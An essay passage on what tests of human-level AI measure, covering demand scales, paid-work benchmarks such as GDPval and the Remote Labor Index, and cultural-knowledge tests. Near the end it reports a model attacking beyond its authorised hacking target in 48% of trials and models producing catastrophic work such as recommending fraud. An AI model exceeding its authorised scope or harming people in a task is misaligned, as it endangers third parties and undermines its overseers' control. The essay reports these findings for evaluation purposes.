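In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an interactive test for any kind of system, including people, animals and machines. It would start with simple environments and adjust the complexity to suit the test-taker. The examiner could stop at any time and still have an estimate. The next year, they and several colleagues gave a simplified version to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard learning program from the 1980s. Q-learning keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation, much like the basic program in Legg and Hutter's ranking. People and Q-learning got similar scores.

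The researchers took the result as a reason to question the test, including its choice of environments and its length, and nobody concluded that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. The environments were small and abstract, so people could make little use of language or their knowledge of the world, and a table of past results was enough to do fairly well. The result also fits Legg and Hutter's suspicion that people might not do especially well on a universal measure.

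The researchers' reaction shows that they already had a standard in mind. If a test scores a person and a very simple program as equally intelligent, we reject the test, because we are surer of the person's intelligence than of the theory behind the test. This isn't necessarily bias, since people can do a huge number of things that Q-learning can't, and a measure of generality that fails to detect the difference is missing something. But in practice, researchers then check even a universal test against humans.

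### Rating tasks by what they demand

Hernández-Orallo later helped develop a method that uses separate scales instead of trying to produce one total. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues rate each test question by what it demands of whoever answers it, using 18 scales they wrote with detailed instructions for each level. The scales include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, knowing what one doesn't know, and several kinds of knowledge. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same scales to choose small sets of test questions, describes how GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale.

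A question about how to divide a restaurant bill in Japan might rate low on quantitative reasoning but higher on "customary" knowledge, which is close to cultural knowledge. After a model has answered many such questions, the researchers can see how its success rate falls as each demand rises. They define the model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. This doesn't require a human baseline, and a new model's results don't change the scale.

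Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 LLMs and 63 kinds of task. They trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It did better than programs that worked directly from the question's text, especially on benchmarks it hadn't seen. Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, reported that the predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right would be correct 80% of the time. The comparison with other programs is better evidence that the ratings measure something real.

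The main advantage for the alien is that a lack of cultural knowledge needn't lower its other scores. If it failed the question about the bill, the examiner could infer from the ratings that it probably didn't know the custom, not that it couldn't do the arithmetic. As with Burnell and colleagues' framework, she would get a profile of abilities, and she wouldn't have to decide how much each one counts until somebody asked whether the alien was generally intelligent.

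People still chose the scales, and an LLM trained on human writing applied them. A rating may therefore describe only what a question demands of a person or an LLM. The alien might find the question hard for some other reason, just as LLMs struggle with vertical lines in rows of digits. The evidence so far comes only from LLMs, so it can't show whether the scales measure what a question demands of every kind of mind.

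## When should a test of human-level AI require cultural knowledge?

Even with separate scores on Zhou and colleagues' scales, an examiner has to decide whether the alien's ignorance of human customs matters, which depends on why she is testing it. If she only wants to know whether it is intelligent, she learns very little by asking about restaurant bills in Japan. If she wants to hire it to manage a restaurant in Osaka, the same question is fair. If she plans to let it act for people without checking everything it does, she needs to know how it copes with customs that no one would think to put in a job description.

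The computer scientist Ernest Davis notes in a chapter for the OECD that some human exams exist to judge whether a person is fit for something. A written driving test does this for people partly because nearly everyone who takes it can already recognise a pedestrian.

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal. Nilsson's later lecture slides list sample jobs, including meeting planner, receptionist, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and computer programmer.

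MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) presents this test as more demanding than another proposal, in which a robot must enrol at a university and earn a degree in the same way as a human student. It also differs greatly from Turing's game because the machine doesn't have to hide what it is. The alien could say that it is an alien and still pass if the bridges it built were sound.

A meeting planner needs far more cultural knowledge than a programmer, but Nilsson didn't expect machines to have it from the start. He argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Employers also expect to teach new staff. A planner who moves from Oslo to Madrid may book her first dinner far too early, but she will learn the local habits within a few weeks. Giving the alien the same few weeks would test how well it learns a culture, while grading it on its first day would mostly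 test what it already knows.

A more recent version of the test again requires some pretence. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer decides to hire it without learning that it is an AI. Mann would say we have "transformative AI" once agents could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The alien might do excellent engineering and still reveal that it isn't human because it can't make small talk.

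### Two samples of paid work

Trying machines out in thousands of jobs would take years, so researchers test them on samples of paid work instead. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. They picked occupations that pay a lot in total wages and consist mostly of work on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and said which they preferred. Each comparison usually took more than an hour, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

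In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for clients on the website Upwork. For each project, they bought the brief, the client's files and the finished work, and they kept 240 projects. They left out physical work, teamwork and anything that required talking to the client. Three evaluators looked at each piece of AI work and decided by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's.

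The table compares the two tests. The later GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and the later Remote Labor Index score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave that Remote Labor Index score as 16.1% in July.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, video, floor plans, audio |
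| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What the score counts | Work that experts judge as good as a professional's or better | Work that a reasonable client would accept as at least as good as a freelancer's |
| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best later score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

OpenAI didn't include GDPval in the results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the best current model may do better than 84.9%.

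A perfect score isn't the right standard for human level on either GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its GDPval comparisons and tied 14%. If two equally good professionals also tied 14% of the time, each would win 43%, and so win or tie 57%. GPT-5.5 scores well above that. On the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer as skilled as the first would presumably score below 100%.

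GPT-5.5 took both tests and scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so two careful samples of paid work support opposite conclusions about whether it can do people's jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) attribute low scores on the Remote Labor Index to the length of the projects and to models' general weakness with pictures and sound. Mazeika and colleagues analysed about 400 evaluations of earlier models and found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Corrupted files have nothing to do with culture, so the low scores are weak evidence that models fail at this work because they don't know enough about people.

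### What the briefs leave out

In one GDPval task, as Brand and Burnham summarize it, a service representative at a government agency has to answer an email about a Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement scheme for US federal employees. The model is supposed to find the rules online. A very good pensions clerk in Lyon might still have to look up nearly everything. She would also have to judge how an American official writes to the public, including how friendly to be and how firmly to say no. The task description gives her role, but it can't include everything that someone in that role takes for granted.

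Law varies even more from place to place. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* contains finance and law questions covering 114 countries and 47 US jurisdictions. No human lawyer could practise in all of them. A firm in Ohio that wants help with contracts should test a system on Ohio's law, but the result would be weak evidence about the system's intelligence unless the system had been able to read that law first.

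In one Remote Labor Index project, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for Skyline Tree Services that explains how the company cares for trees and makes viewers trust the brand. The client supplies only one file, a recording of the voiceover, and doesn't explain what makes a tree surgeon look trustworthy. An American animator might draw a worker in a clean uniform and a hard hat, talking to a homeowner on a tidy lawn. The alien would have to learn that viewers like to see a smile, and that showing a chainsaw too close to the camera could undermine their trust.

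Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading the work with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They switched to judging the work as a whole from the client's point of view, which made the evaluators' taste part of the test. This makes sense for advertising, which fails if the audience dislikes it. According to the Center for AI Safety, Claude Fable 5's version was smoother than those of earlier models but still not good enough for a client to accept.

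An examiner could measure how much worse the alien does because it doesn't know what people like. She could give it the brief alone, and then a similar brief with fifty successful advertisements from the same country and notes on why people liked them. If its work improved a lot, that would suggest it had lacked cultural knowledge. If its work improved only a little, that would suggest a problem with its animation or its ability to learn from examples. An advertising agency might care only about the first result, but someone studying intelligence would learn more from the difference between the two.

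### Whose knowledge?

Culture is harder to notice in ordinary exams, where it looks like general knowledge. For several years, developers used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, as a standard test of what LLMs know. Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined 50 questions from each subject for *Global MMLU* (2024) and found that 28% of the 2,850 required knowledge specific to a culture, a region or a dialect. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. A question about the US Constitution still requires knowledge of the United States after it is translated into Yoruba.

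Suppose a scholar knows the answer to every question that doesn't depend on culture and has to guess the rest. Each question has four options, so she would score

72% + (28% / 4) = 79%

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates that experts in each subject would get 89.8% on its test, MMLU. A scholar in Dhaka who knew nothing about Europe or the United States would score lower than that even if she made no mistakes in physics or logic. This is an extreme case, since a real scholar in Dhaka would know plenty about both. But she would need to have learned about two societies to get the score that a scholar in Chicago could get by knowing one.

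Researchers have since written tests of everyday knowledge from many countries. For *Global PIQA* (2025), 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote practical questions in 116 languages and dialects. Over half of the questions written separately for each language mention local foods, customs or traditions. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in some languages than in others, which is a large gap when guessing between the two options would give 50%. Some of the gap may be due to the language rather than the customs, since the models were trained on far less text in the languages where they did badly.

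*CulturalBench* (2025) avoids part of this problem by asking about 45 countries and regions in English. On its harder version, people scored 92.4% and the best model 61.5%. The models dated from 2024, so current ones probably do better. Still, the result shows that a system can pass university exams and yet answer questions about a culture's food and manners much less accurately than ordinary people from that culture.

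### Which humans?

The term "human-level" also doesn't specify which humans a system has to match. Fletcher and Khan point out that companies' definitions of AGI could refer to the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person, an average of everybody, or humanity as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" is more specific, but someone still has to specify where that adult was educated. Partly for this reason, Majumdar calls human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison".

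In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues gave a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey, which covers matters such as religion, family and trust, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in resemblance across countries.

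The researchers also used a task in which people say which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and a beard. Someone who sorts by category will pair hair with a beard, while someone who thinks about how things are used will pair shampoo with hair. The model mostly sorted by category, as people in Western countries tend to. Both answers are sensible, so a test that counted only one as correct would favour people and machines that think that way. The study is from 2023, and its survey measures values rather than ability. It is still a reason to be cautious when a company reports that its model matches "humans", because the model may resemble some groups of people more than others.

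An experiment on Iranian manners shows that people can score far below a human level set by members of another culture. *Taarof* is a convention of ritual politeness in which people often decline what they want and offer what they don't expect anyone to accept. A taxi driver may tell a passenger that the ride is free, and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying, perhaps several times. In 2025 Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 short scenes and asked people and LLMs how they would respond. When the situation called for taarof, native Persian speakers responded appropriately about 82% of the time, and five LLMs did so between 34% and 42% of the time. People with no Iranian background scored about 42%.

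Each group had only eleven people, so these percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be an accident. If we took the Iranians as the human baseline, the other people would be as far below human level as the best machines. They were unfamiliar with a custom, and an Iranian who doesn't know how much to tip could do just as badly on an American test. The scores are therefore nearly useless for judging who is intelligent, but they are what a hotel manager in Isfahan needs when choosing an assistant to deal with guests.

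### Instructions nobody finishes

The passenger in the taxi gets no warning that the driver doesn't mean what he says. Many requests between people depend on similar unstated conventions, though the consequences of missing them are usually smaller. Someone who asks an assistant to "let the neighbours know about the party" probably wants a friendly note sent a few days ahead, and would be annoyed if it sent a formal notice at midnight. Spelling out every expectation would often take her longer than doing the job herself.

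Patwardhan and colleagues tested a workplace version of the problem. They cut their GDPval instructions to 42% of the original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find certain figures or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Most of the missing details were about the task rather than American culture, but the model needed a similar ability to work out what the person giving the instructions had taken for granted.

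Later models have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In June 2026 The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* described AA-Briefcase, a test that sets projects based on thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Strong models usually handled the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. Similarly, Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model scored 12% on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026.

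An average score can hide the failures that matter most to someone who relies on a system. Experts recruited by Patwardhan and colleagues rated GPT-5's work in the comparisons it lost and called about 3% of it catastrophic, a category that included insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 1.8% of its work was catastrophic. Someone who gave it twenty such tasks a week and checked none of them could expect a catastrophic failure about every three weeks. Only some of these failures come from missing a convention, and GPT-5 is more than a year old, but the calculation shows why a high rate of good work isn't enough to justify relying on a system.

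OpenAI says its models are improving at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes a test in which about 100 users wrote the tasks, supplied personal background and set the criteria for a good answer. Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released nine months earlier. Astra scored 93.1% on finding the right kindergarten after a move.

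OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and the people who set the criteria already used ChatGPT. The word "kindergarten" also means different things in different countries. In the United States it is usually the first year of school, for children of about five, while in Germany it takes children from about three. A family that moved from Ohio to Bremen could get a well-researched answer about the wrong kind of kindergarten, and we can't tell from one overall score how often that would happen.

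Asking about a culture's norms is often better than already knowing them. A new colleague from abroad may be reliable if she asks before doing anything that could offend, and so could the alien. But Brand and Burnham note that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test they reviewed all give the system one set of instructions and then grade what it produces, so it has no one to ask. Such a test penalises careful newcomers as well as careless ones. An examiner who wants to know whether people can rely on a system should let it ask questions, and count both its useful questions and the serious mistakes it makes without asking. She should also include instructions from several societies, because the hardest part for a newcomer is suspecting that there is something to ask about.

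A system may understand what people want and still not do it. OpenAI built another test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible hacking task and may attack only an authorised target. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. The limit was part of the task, so knowing more about human manners would probably not have helped Sol much. An examiner therefore has to test separately whether a system can guess limits and whether it respects them.

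### Dangerous without small talk

Suppose the two towns get tired of arguing and ask the alien to solve their water shortage by itself. It designs a dam that would supply both towns for a century at half the expected cost. The reservoir would cover a hillside where both towns have buried their dead for three hundred years. No one told the alien about graves, because no one imagined it would need to be told. The alien's superb engineering is part of the problem, because a worse engineer could not have got the dam built.

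If the examiner had treated ignorance of human customs as a sign of low intelligence, she might have expected little from the alien and supervised it lightly. To judge how dangerous it is, she needs to test directly what it can do and how far it could get without help. Astra's computer security tests are an example. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks and solved 88% of the tasks in another that required working out what a program does without its source code. It also found previously unknown flaws and used them to break into well-protected web browsers. OpenAI puts Astra in the most serious category for this ability under its own safety rules.

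Astra was trained on a great deal of human text, so it isn't an example of a powerful system with little knowledge of humans. But the tests that revealed the danger don't require any knowledge of songs, manners or national history. A system trained only on software might pass them while failing every question about tipping, though it would still need knowledge of programmers' technical conventions. If a government applied safety rules only to "human-level" systems, and defined that level partly by general knowledge, the rules might not cover such a system.
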